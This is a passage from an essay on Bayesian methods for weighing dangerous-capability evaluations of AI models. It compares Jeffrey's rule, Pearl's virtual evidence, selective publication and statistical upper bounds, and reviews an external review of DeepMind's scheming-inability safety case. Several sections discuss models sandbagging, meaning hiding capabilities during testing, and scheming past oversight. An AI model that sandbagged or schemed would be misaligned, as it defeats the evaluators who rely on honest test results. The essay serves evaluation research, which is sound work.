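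David Schum, whose work on testimony Taroni and colleagues use, would decide whether a case calls for Jeffrey's rule by asking who assesses the witness's credibility. The rule suits a witness who assesses his own, for example by saying he is 70 per cent sure of what he saw. Schum was more interested in witnesses who say flatly that something happened and leave the listener to decide how far to believe them.

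A log that contains only the word "fail" is like Schum's flat testimony. The evaluator still has to judge from the test's error rates whether the entry is right, which is closer to Pearl's virtual evidence. She has an input for Jeffrey's rule if an expert has read the transcripts and decided how probable it is that the model really failed, given everything he knows, including how likely a true failure was before the test. She can check whether he included that prior probability by asking what he would have concluded from the same transcripts if he had expected the model to pass. If his answer is still 0.80, he is probably describing the transcripts or the test and not his final belief.

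She also has to be willing to adopt his figure. If he started at 0.50 for a true failure and she started at 0.74, they could agree fully about what the transcripts show and still end with different probabilities. If she adopted his 0.80, she would also be adopting his prior for S, perhaps without knowing what it was.

Outsiders have even less information for judging the expert's probability, and Jeffrey's rule offers no way to tell a careful 0.80 from a careless one. Yablo repeats a common complaint that the rule turns observation into a black box from which probabilities appear by magic, and remarks that crime labs are not supposed to throw away their samples. A team that uses the rule should keep the transcripts and write down the expert's reasons so that someone else can reach an independent figure.

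### Trpin's objection

Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that the rule can lead people to near certainty in a falsehood even when rigidity holds. His example is a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. Every part of a sample of strain B has a particular characteristic, while any given part of a sample of strain A has it with probability 0.75. Freya's sample is strain B, but she starts with probability 0.5 for each strain. She inspects 40 different parts, all of which have the characteristic, but each inspection leaves her only 70 per cent sure that the part has it.

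Her probability for the wrong strain is 60 per cent after one inspection, 89 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after forty. Even if she had started 99 per cent sure of the correct strain, B, two inspections would have brought her down to 53 per cent.

An evaluator could make the same error with 40 transcripts. Suppose the model either genuinely fails every task or genuinely fails each task with probability 0.75. If each transcript leaves her 70 per cent sure that the failure was genuine, she will end up nearly certain that the model can do about a quarter of the tasks, even though every failure was genuine.

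Trpin's explanation is that repeated use of the rule pulls Freya's expectation for the next part of the sample towards 0.70. Strain A, at 75 per cent, fits that expectation better than strain B. The rule therefore favours the hypothesis whose likelihood is closest to her level of certainty, although she wanted to know which strain she had. Trpin proves that if her certainty is constant and lies between 75 and 100 per cent, her probability for strain B settles at a fixed value. That value is above one half only if she is more than 87.5 per cent sure each time. At a constant 90 per cent, it would be 0.60, however many parts she inspected.

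One reply is that Freya's evidence was misleading and the rule handled it correctly. Before her first inspection, she gave the characteristic a probability of 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1. The inspection lowered this to 0.70. So by her own assessment, each inspection was evidence for the strain that sometimes lacks the characteristic.

Trpin answers that the evidence was not misleading in an objective sense, since Freya always thought the truth more likely than not. He also describes a case in which the rule at first moves the probability in the right direction and then stalls. An observer watches a friend repeatedly roll a die in dim light. All six faces are blue, but the observer thinks the die might have four blue faces and two red. After each roll, he is 70 per cent sure that it landed blue. If he starts with a probability of 0.01 for the all-blue die, that probability rises towards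 0.10 but never exceeds it, however many times the die is rolled.

The reply still seems to me the better diagnosis. An observer who reports 70 per cent every time, whatever he expected beforehand, is probably reporting how well he can see, not what he believes after taking everything into account. Freya has made the mistake about the 0.70 credence forty times in a row, but Trpin is right that nothing in the rule would alert her to it.

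Trpin considers letting people's expectations affect what they take from an observation. Suppose one person is 99.9 per cent sure that a die is all red, and another is equally sure that it is all blue. Both see a photograph so murky that the top face could be either colour. If each adopts a credence of 0.5 in red and applies the rule, both end up at 50:50 between an all-red and an all-blue die, which is absurd after such a poor photograph. They would be more sensible to ignore it. But Trpin worries that if people are allowed to ignore any observation that conflicts with a strong prior, they might never correct a wrong one. They could also excuse every failure of the rule by saying that they should not have applied it.

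The betting argument for Bayes' rule also applies to Jeffrey's rule, but it does not guarantee accurate beliefs. According to Trpin, Armendt proved in 1980 that a bookmaker can lead people into a sure loss if they depart from Jeffrey's rule when rigidity holds, and Skyrms proved in 1987 that this cannot happen to people who follow the rule. A bookmaker who knows no more than Freya does therefore cannot lead her into a sure loss, but she is still wrong about the bacteria.

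### When it matters how the model failed

Yablo discusses cases where rigidity fails because people learn something about how a proposition is true while learning that it is true. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a fair coin behind a curtain. If a reliable sign announces only that at least one coin landed heads, the probability that both did is 1/3. Suppose instead that an observer sees one coin land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, while the other stays hidden. She also learns that at least one landed heads, but her probability of two heads is 1/2 because the hidden coin is still as likely to be heads as tails.

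Yablo proposes a rule called active conditioning for such cases. Like Jeffrey's rule, it takes a weighted average of old conditional probabilities, but its weights are the probabilities of the different things the observation may have shown. The person who saw a coin land heads gives equal weight to having seen Al's coin and having seen Betty's. A defender of Bayes' rule would say that this person has more evidence than the one who read the sign, and should condition on all of it. Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but doubts that people can formulate such evidence in practice.

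A model that truly fails a test might miss only the last step of each task, or it might never find a workable approach. The evaluator's probability of 0.027 that the model has the capability, given a true failure, is an average over both cases. If the transcripts show that the model missed only the last steps, that probability is too low, even if she remains 80 per cent sure that the model would truly fail.

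She may not need Yablo's rule to deal with this, because she can apply Jeffrey's to three possibilities instead of two. Suppose that her prior of 0.74 for a true failure consisted of 0.10 for a narrow failure and 0.64 for a clear one, and that the probability of the capability was 0.15 given a narrow failure and 0.008 given a clear one. These figures agree with her original 0.027. After reading the transcripts, she gives 0.20 to a true pass, 0.60 to a narrow failure and 0.20 to a clear one. Then

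new P(C) = 0.20 × 0.692 + 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.008 = 0.230.

With only two possibilities, the same 80 per cent confidence in a true failure gave 0.160, which was below her prior of 0.20, but with three the result is above it. She should settle on the three possibilities, and on the probability of the capability given each, before anyone opens the transcripts. If she decides what a narrow failure would show only after seeing one, she can no longer be confident that the 0.15 is the probability she held beforehand.

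## Virtual evidence and conditioning on the report

An outside evaluator often has the log entry but no expert's opinion of the transcripts. She may still have some idea of how often the test records the wrong result, which is the input Pearl's method of virtual evidence needs. In the running example, she now takes "80 per cent reliable" to mean that the log is right 80 per cent of the time when the model would truly pass, and 80 per cent of the time when it would truly fail.

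### Adding a node for the report

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly affects the probability of another. The evaluator's network starts with an arrow from C to S, which carries her probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a true pass. Pearl's method adds a node for the report, R, with an arrow from S to R and two more numbers:

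P("fail" | not S) = 0.8 and P("fail" | S) = 0.2.

She is certain that the log shows "fail", so she conditions on R = "fail". She multiplies each entry in her original table by the probability that the log would show "fail" in that case.

| | S (would truly pass) | not S (would truly fail) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (has the capability) | 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.052 |
| not C (lacks it) | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 0.592 |
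| Total | 0.052 | 0.592 | 0.644 |

The total, 0.644, is the probability of a "fail" entry before she opened the log. Dividing by it gives

P(C | "fail") = 0.052 / 0.644 = 0.081.

The log entry divides the odds of the capability by about 2.8, whereas certainty of a true failure would divide them by 9. Her probability of a true failure rises from 0.74 to 0.92. If the entry had been "pass", the same method would have raised the probability of the capability to 0.42.

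This is ordinary conditioning, so she can correct the result later. Suppose she learns that a crashed tool gave every log an even chance of reading "fail" regardless of the model. The two rates become 0.9 and 0.6, and recalculating gives 0.153.

The word "virtual" comes from cases with no actual report. A listener who half recognises a voice can pretend that she has received a report, and say how much more probable that report would be if the actor were Gielgud than if he were someone else. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) traces this approach to the 1980s. In 1986 Cheeseman and Nilsson represented new knowledge as an unspecified proposition V, and stated the probability of the finding given V. Pearl, in the same year, and Heckerman, in 1988, stated likelihood ratios instead. "80 per cent reliable" could describe either kind of quantity, so the ambiguity is as old as the method.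 In a capability evaluation the report is real, and Pearl's method adds to Bayes' rule only the requirement to write down the error rates.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the answer. If an archivist lost half of all logs at random, the two probabilities of reading "fail" would drop to 0.4 and 0.1, and the answer would still be 0.081.

The network also assumes that the log depends on the capability only through the true test state, since there is no arrow from C to R. Sandbagging could violate this assumption. If models with the dangerous capability are more likely to hide what they can do, a model that would truly pass is more likely to be logged as "fail" when it has the capability than when it lacks it. Suppose this error rate is 0.4 for models with the capability and still 0.2 for the others. The probability of C is then 0.129. Adding the arrow and estimating separate rates would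 fix the problem, although it is hard to see where an evaluator would get those rates.

### Why the answers differ

The same log and the same "80 per cent" have now produced three answers.

| What the evaluator takes herself to know | Factor applied to the odds of a true failure | New probability of a true failure | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model would truly fail | infinite | 1 | 0.027 |
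| After weighing everything, a true failure has probability 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| The log is right 80 per cent of the time | 4 | 0.92 | 0.081 |

The gap between 0.160 and 0.081 comes from two interpretations of "80 per cent", not from any disagreement about the test suite. Before the test, the odds of a true failure were 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8 to 1. Under Jeffrey's rule, 80 per cent means that the odds end at 4 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied them by only 1.4. Under Pearl's method, it means that the evidence multiplies the odds by 4, to about 11 to 1. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) repeats Goldszmidt and Pearl's terms for the two kinds of figure, in which a final credence is a judgement with "all things considered" and a likelihood ratio is one with "nothing else considered".

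A factor of 1.4 is weak, since a log that is right only 58 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin flip, would be enough to move the evaluator from 0.74 to 0.80. Anyone who meant to describe a fairly good test but entered 0.80 as a final credence has discarded most of the test's evidence.

Misreading the 70 per cent is a worse error because it can reverse the direction of the update. Reading it as a final credence raised the probability of the capability to 0.227, but reading it as the rate at which the log is right lowers the probability to 0.114.

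Chan and Darwiche proved that one can always translate between Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence. A Jeffrey update becomes virtual evidence when each possible state is given a likelihood proportional to its new probability divided by its old one. Here the likelihoods are 0.80/0.74 = 1.08 for a true failure and 0.20/0.26 = 0.77 for a true pass, and their ratio is again 1.4. The reverse translation multiplies each old probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the evaluator 0.92 for a true failure, and using that in Jeffrey's rule gives her 0.081. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* adds that neither rule can raise the probability of a state that already has probability zero.

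The translation can be used to check what a final credence implies. In the example with a true pass, a narrow failure and a clear failure, the evaluator's credences moved from 0.26, 0.10 and 0.64 to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. Dividing each new credence by the old one shows that she treated the transcripts as about 19 times as probable given a narrow failure as given a clear one. That ratio may be right, but she would probably want to reread the transcripts before defending it.

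It also lets her use an expert's evidence without adopting his prior. Suppose the transcripts raised his probability of a true failure from 0.50 to 0.80. His odds went from 1 to 4, so the transcripts multiplied them by 4. Applying that factor to her own starting probability of 0.74 gives 0.92 for a true failure and 0.081 for the capability, whereas adopting his 0.80 gave 0.160 for the capability. An expert who writes for readers with different priors should therefore report the factor, or at least his own prior.

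### Correction and improvement

Bart Jacobs illustrates the disagreement with a disease that affects 1 per cent of people. The test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who do not. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80 per cent certain that it is positive. After a definite positive, the probability of disease would be about 15 per cent, and after a definite negative about 0.1 per cent. Jeffrey's rule averages these two probabilities with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gives 12 per cent. Pearl's method gives about 3 per cent.

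Jeffrey's rule gives the stronger update in this case, whereas it gave the weaker one in the evaluator's, because the prior probability of a positive result was only about 6 per cent. Anyone who ends at 80 per cent must therefore have seen evidence that multiplied the odds by about 64. The evaluator already expected a failure, so multiplying the odds by 1.4 was enough to reach 80 per cent. If the disease affects 10 per cent of people, as in Jacobs's 2025 talk, *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning*, Jeffrey's rule gives 54 per cent and Pearl's gives 26 per cent.

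Jacobs suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correction, where people adjust to a new state of affairs that conflicts with what they predicted, and Pearl's is for improvement, where they add a piece of evidence to what they already believe. He points out that a Pearl update changes nothing if the evidence is equally probable in every state, while a Jeffrey update changes nothing if the new figure equals the old prediction. For the evaluator, this means that nothing changes under Pearl's rule if the log is right 50 per cent of the time, or under Jeffrey's if the final credence is 0.74. She can therefore find out what her colleague means by asking him which figure would leave her credence unchanged. If he says 50 per cent, he means how often the log is right.

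Jacobs admits that his labels are vague, and in the 2025 talk he still answered "Unclear!" to the question of when to use which rule. One difficulty is that a final credence need not involve surprise. The colleague who spent a day on the transcripts had expected to see a failure and saw something like one. Jeffrey's rule still suits his final credence of 0.80, because he had already weighed everything he knew.

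Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method can give very different answers, as an example with a burglar alarm shows. Burglaries have a probability of 1 per cent, and the alarm almost always sounds when there is one and almost never otherwise. Somebody is 70 per cent sure of having heard it. A textbook by David Barber applies Jeffrey's rule, which makes a burglary 69 per cent probable. Jacobs calculates that Pearl's method makes it about 2 per cent. Since the alarm hardly ever sounds, a final credence of 70 per cent that it did would require hearing good enough to multiply the odds more than 200 times. A person woken by a faint ringing who says "70 per cent" has probably not taken that into account, so 2 per cent is likely to be nearer the truth.

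Munk and colleagues offer a more workable test, which is to take the statement of uncertainty literally. Jeffrey's rule applies if the statement gives a distribution for the finding itself ("the model would truly fail with probability 0.80"). Virtual evidence applies if it compares how well different states explain the evidence ("a true failure is four times as likely as a false one to produce this log"). They add a third method for information about how the finding is distributed under a particular hypothesis, as when a student repeats an exact measurement with a shaky apparatus. They present these as guidelines that people can reject. The guidelines do not settle a remark as vague as "80 per cent reliable", so somebody has to ask the speaker what it means.

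Their experiments show when the choice of reading matters. In a problem where every quantity followed a bell curve, the readings gave indistinguishable answers when the prior was very vague and the measurement error small, but very different answers when the prior was about as narrow as the error. In a simulation of a planet crossing in front of its star, the readings agreed on most features of the orbit but not on its period. In the running example, the equivalent of a vague prior is an even chance of a true pass. With that prior, a log that is right 80 per cent of the time would also produce a final credence of 0.80, so the two readings would agree. Evaluators seldom have that prior, because they usually have some idea of whether a model will pass.

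Munk and colleagues also prove that Jeffrey's rule can conflict with the model it starts from, which virtual evidence never does. Someone's current credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold after looking, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose the evaluator plans to be 80 per cent sure of whichever result the log shows. Her probability of a true failure will then be 0.80 after a "fail" and 0.20 after a "pass". These average to her starting credence of 0.74 only if she expects a "fail" 90 per cent of the time, but a log that is right 80 per cent of the time would show "fail" only 64 per cent of the time. If she had started at 0.85, no frequency would work. Freya, the microbiologist, fails the same check because her starting credence of 0.875 could move only to 0.70.

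### How the report came to be published

People outside a company see only what it chose to publish, not the log, so their R should be "the company published 'fail'". The probability of R depends on what the company tends to publish as well as on how reliable the test is.

Selective publication does not always change how strong a published result is as evidence. Suppose that a company runs the suite once, always publishes a "fail", and publishes a "pass" only half the time. A published "fail" is as strong evidence as before, since its probability is still 0.8 for a true failure and 0.2 for a true pass. But silence is now evidence too, and outsiders who know that the test took place and hear nothing should raise the probability of the capability to 0.42, just as they would for a published "pass".

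Choosing among several runs changes how much evidence a "fail" provides. The following figures assume that each run is right 80 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others.

| Publication rule | P(published "fail", given S) | P(published "fail", given not S) | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, always published | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.081 |
| Three runs, "fail" published if any run fails | 0.488 | 0.992 | 0.125 |
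| Three runs, "fail" published only if all fail | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.031 |

An outsider who sees only the word "fail" cannot tell these apart. If the rule is to publish a "fail" when any run fails, the other two runs may have passed, and the full record would then have given the capability a probability of 0.42. The 0.031 also needs caution, because a fault shared by all three runs, such as a missing tool, would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

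Benchmark scores raise the same problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who try many prompts or programs on the same questions and report the best score. That score may not match how the system would do on new questions. For a dangerous capability, trying many prompts is good elicitation, and a "fail" after many attempts is stronger evidence than a "fail" after one. But readers have to know how many attempts were made.

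Public leaderboards select too, since they often show only the top few systems at each date. Yanan Long (2026) studies this "top-k reporting" in *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, asking how close the best systems are to a ceiling and when they got there. Long constructs an example with 1,000 systems in which one final leaderboard fits two different histories. The leaders come within 0.05 of the ceiling at time 23.03 in one history and at 75.13 in the other. If both histories would produce the same final record, its likelihood ratio between them is 1, so it can't show which one happened, though a series of earlier snapshots might.

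The evidence that snapshots help in practice is mixed. In the synthetic tests in Long's *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting*, a method using repeated snapshots gets 219 of 225 yes-or-no decisions right, but a matched method using only the final record does equally well. The snapshots do better at recovering the path the leaders took. In a companion abstract, *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting*, Long concedes that the method's uncertainty ranges are still poorly calibrated. In the work on public archives, Long's candidate model of selection fails its own checks, including prediction of the real records. So Long has a convincing example of what selection can hide, but no dependable way yet to correct for it. It is simpler to ask the company how many runs there were and what it would have published had they gone differently.

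### Error rates known only roughly

So far the evaluator has used 0.8 and 0.2 as if she knew them exactly. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling* lets her enter a range for each rate instead. This produces a credal network, which represents every Bayesian network whose rates fall within those ranges. The answer is the lowest and highest probability that any of these networks gives.

The paper's example is a physical examination for a torn knee ligament. Among 40 patients, the examination was positive for 17 of the 23 who had the injury and 3 of the 17 who did not. To get ranges from such small numbers, the method imagines one more patient in each group and lets that patient's result go either way. The detection rate then lies between 17/24 and 18/24, and the false positive rate between 3/18 and 4/18. For a patient whose prior probability of injury is 0.2, the observed rates give 0.51 after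 a positive examination. The ranges give about 0.44 to 0.53. (The paper prints 1/3 as the lower figure, but this does not follow from its own numbers.)

Suppose the evaluator's 80 per cent comes from a check on 20 models whose true state was somehow established. The log read "fail" for 8 of the 10 that would truly fail and 2 of the 10 that would truly pass. Adding one imaginary model to each group gives a probability of the capability between 0.075 and 0.104, which is surely too narrow a range for a check on 20 models. With conventional 95 per cent confidence intervals, the rate of "fail" readings could be from 44 to 97 per cent in the first group and from 3 to 56 per cent in the second, and the probability of the capability could be from 0.033 to 0.230. This range includes her prior of 0.20, so she could not be confident that the "fail" should lower her probability at all.

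If she knew nothing about the error rates, the probability of the capability could be anywhere from 0.027, its value if a failure were certain, to 0.69, its value if a pass were certain. Jeffrey's rule also works with ranges. If an expert is between 70 and 90 per cent sure of a true failure, the probability of the capability is between 0.094 and 0.227.

Ranges also help her decide which error rate to check first. Suppose she fixes the rate of "fail" entries at 0.8 for models that would truly fail, and lets the rate for models that would truly pass vary from 0.1 to 0.4. The probability of the capability then lies between 0.055 and 0.126. If she instead fixes the rate for models that would truly pass at 0.2 and varies the other over an equally wide range, from 0.65 to 0.95, the probability lies between 0.073 and 0.092. If her time is limited, she should therefore check how often models that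 would truly pass get a "fail" entry.

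## Weighing evaluations without posterior probabilities

With error rates from a check on 20 models, the evaluator could only place the probability of the capability between 0.033 and 0.230. Some evaluators think such figures involve so much guesswork that they prefer not to compute a posterior. They may instead grade in words how strongly the evidence supports a claim, or report an upper limit on the model's success rate on the test.

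### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) is a detailed example of grading in words. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months (roughly four person-months in total) reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

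DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because the model did badly on tests of both.

For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered with one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. A grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true.

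| Claim | Confirmation for stealth | Confirmation for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good proxy for the ability | moderate | weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | moderate | moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | weak | weak |

The situational-awareness suite has eleven tasks, but the reviewers judged that nine follow one pattern, in which the model must realise that it cannot finish without changing a configuration file. They therefore did not count the tasks as eleven independent pieces of evidence. They also thought the failures might come from a model giving up too early or handling tools badly, even if it understood its situation. Most of the tasks also fit into a single session, so the suite would miss awareness that a model builds up over several sessions.

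### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

The reviewers decided against reporting likelihood ratios because the likelihoods would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

Subjectivity is the weakest of these reasons, because answering the reviewers' question already means estimating a likelihood ratio. Their method comes from *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), and Bloomfield also worked on the review. One measure in that method is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used for codebreaking in the Second World War. A reviewer who writes "moderate" has therefore made a rough judgement of that ratio. The word avoids false precision, but so does a range such as "between 3 and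 10", and readers can calculate with a range.

Overlap between tasks is a better reason for caution. Suppose each of the eleven awareness tasks, taken alone, had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the eleven ratios would give 86, which looks like overwhelming evidence. If the nine similar tasks together provide only as much evidence as one, the product is only 3.4. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks for dependent evidence, but somebody still has to estimate how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

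The reviewers' best reason for weighing evaluations without posterior probabilities is the dispute over what the tests measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, part of a valid assessment is that the evaluations accurately measure the capabilities they claim to assess. If they do not, calculating more carefully from the scores will not help.

Some of the reviewers' objections concerned DeepMind's reasoning rather than the scores. DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth rests on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers reply with two accidents in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in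 45 minutes.

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. One good counterexample is enough to cast doubt on the premise, and no likelihood ratio for the test results would have revealed it.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that weighing it made them examine it from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if time permits. Its main benefit may have been the list of rival explanations for each failure, which a team could write without choosing grades.

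### Combining the grades

DeepMind's argument requires only that the model lack stealth or situational awareness. The evidence weakly confirms that it lacks stealth, and likewise for situational awareness, but there is no rule for working out from these two grades how strongly the evidence confirms that the model lacks at least one of them.

Using probabilities at least shows what information is missing, which here is how the two inabilities are related. Suppose that the probability of each inability started at 0.5 and that weak evidence raised it to 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability that the model lacks at least one ability rises from 0.75 to 0.84. If models always have both abilities or neither, it rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. After the weak evidence, the probability of that would be 0.36 if the inabilities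 are independent and 0.6 if they always occur together.

Grades can also fail to carry over from one claim to the next in an argument. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, someone draws a card from a pack and announces that it is an ace. This raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4, but the probability that it is red stays at 1/2, even though the ace of hearts is red. Evidence can thus strongly confirm a claim without supporting something the claim logically implies. A reviewer therefore cannot infer the grade of the conclusion about deployment from the grades of the steps leading to it, and has to grade the conclusion directly, as the DeepMind reviewers did.

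Other schemes have similar gaps. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to count the doubts about an argument and report how many the authors have resolved, for example "nine out of ten". The scheme does not define how much confidence should rise with each doubt resolved. If the remaining doubt is whether the model was sandbagging throughout the evaluation, resolving the other nine should add little confidence.

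Combining numerical probabilities still requires judgement about how the claims fit together. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take three supporting claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and compare several formulas for the conclusion. If the argument needs all three claims and nobody knows how they are related, the cautious approach is to add the doubts (0.1, 0.15 and 0.2) and subtract the total from 1, which gives 0.55. If each claim supports the conclusion independently, the doubts are multiplied before subtracting, which gives 0.997. Probabilities have an advantage over grades here because whoever combines them has to choose a formula, and a critic can object to that choice.

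Bloomfield and Rushby also rework an estimate from an AI safety case. The claim was that a dangerous function would be out of service within a week, which required the developer to detect an attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. The estimates for these steps were 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Adding up the doubts gives a confidence of zero, while multiplying the estimates gives 22 per cent. They consider the product exact here, because each step depends on the success of the one before.

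Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of failures involving both verbal and numerical estimates. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster although engineers had serious doubts about the seals. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that measures of confirmation help people judge whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its denial, but that an assessor who has accepted the evidence still needs a posterior for the claim. The DeepMind reviewers therefore stopped earlier than the method's inventors would have.

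Stopping early is defensible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied the same framework to a case about cyber misuse, expected comparative judgements to add useful information before a deployment decision even if they could not provide an absolute probability. For example, a developer who learns that the step from test to deployment is the weakest part of its argument can work on that step next.

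### Upper limits on the success rate

Statistical bounds avoid both the grades and the prior. Suppose that a model attempts a task 520 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)^520. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harmful output for a test in which 520 prompts produce none. The limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one harmful output in 174 attempts. With 2,100 prompts and no harmful output, it would be 0.14 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers.

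"95 per cent" means that if testers used this method many times, the limit would fall below the true rate in no more than 5 per cent of cases. It does not mean that this model's true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.57 per cent. Calculating that probability would require a prior.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the question as a one-sided test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate in advance, then calculates the greatest probability of seeing as few successes as she observed if the model's true rate were at least that high. If this probability is 5 per cent or less, she concludes that the rate is below the threshold. For a threshold of 1 per cent, she needs 299 attempts without a success, or 473 with one.

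A small test may be unable to show that a model's success rate is below a threshold, even if the model fails every attempt. A model with a success rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures cannot show that the rate is below 1 per cent. A test can also be too small to reliably clear models that are below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times below the threshold, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, and a single success stops the tester from clearing it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings lack statistical power at the thresholds that their policy claims imply.

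A team that tests many capabilities needs even stronger evidence for each one. If it tests 20 capabilities and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false clearance on each, the risk of at least one false clearance can be much higher. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 20, so the team needs 597 clean attempts per capability instead of 299.

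Testers often want to look at results as they come in and stop early, but this can invalidate an ordinary bound. Suppose a tester plans to clear a model after 299 attempts if it has no successes, but to continue to 473 if it has exactly one and clear it if there are no more. Either test alone (no successes in 299 attempts, or at most one in 473) would clear a model with a 1 per cent success rate just under 5 per cent of the time, but the combined plan would clear it about 7.6 per cent of the time.

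A sequential test accounts for repeated looks at the results. After every attempt, the tester updates a likelihood ratio between two success rates, and she stops once it is large or small enough. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) uses such a test to detect unsafe machines. To compare success rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent with error rates of about 5 per cent each way, the tester starts the ratio at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 1.009, favouring the lower rate, and each success divides it by 10. She accepts the lower rate if the ratio reaches 19 and the higher rate if it falls to 1/19.

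Testing would end after 326 attempts for a model that never succeeds, and usually after 581 for one that succeeds once. A fixed-size test with error rates of at most 5 per cent would take 628 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction in attempts at up to 40 per cent when the model lacks the capability.

These tests count successes at a predefined task. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead bound the probability that the next run will reveal a previously unseen kind of failure. Their bound holds no matter when the tester stops. The basic version assumes that testers recognise every failure and sample tasks as they would occur in deployment. The paper also extends the bound to cases where the mix of tasks differs from deployment in a known way and where automatic labels are imperfect.

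### What the limits leave out

A model may be capable of a task even when the upper limit on its success rate is low. If a broken tool makes every run fail, even a fully capable model will score zero out of 520, and the calculated upper limit will still be 0.57 per cent. More runs with the same broken tool would lower that limit without providing more information about the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a sequel to *Declare and Justify*, lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a basic limitation of evaluations.

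A low success rate may also offer little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. The limit is defined so that a model with a success rate of 0.57 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in another 520 attempts. If the attacker can recognise a success, such a model has the capability for practical purposes.

The attempts may not be independent either. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a standard correction. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts.

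The same paper uses Anthropic's report on Claude 2 to show that the choice of unit matters. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, and for four of them it judged a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

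Even a correct rate of harmful responses on the test prompts does not limit the rate in deployment unless the two sets of prompts are related. The harmful responses in deployment might all come from a kind of request that the test hardly included.

### The prior in a release decision

A Bayesian can reply that leaving out the prior only hides it, because anyone who decides whether to release a model has to judge how probable the capability is after the test. Suppose a company would hold back a model if the probability of the capability were 0.10 or more. In the running example, a "fail" multiplies the odds of the capability by 0.35, so releasing the model makes sense only if the prior was below about 0.24. With a prior of 0.60, the probability after the same "fail" would be 0.35.

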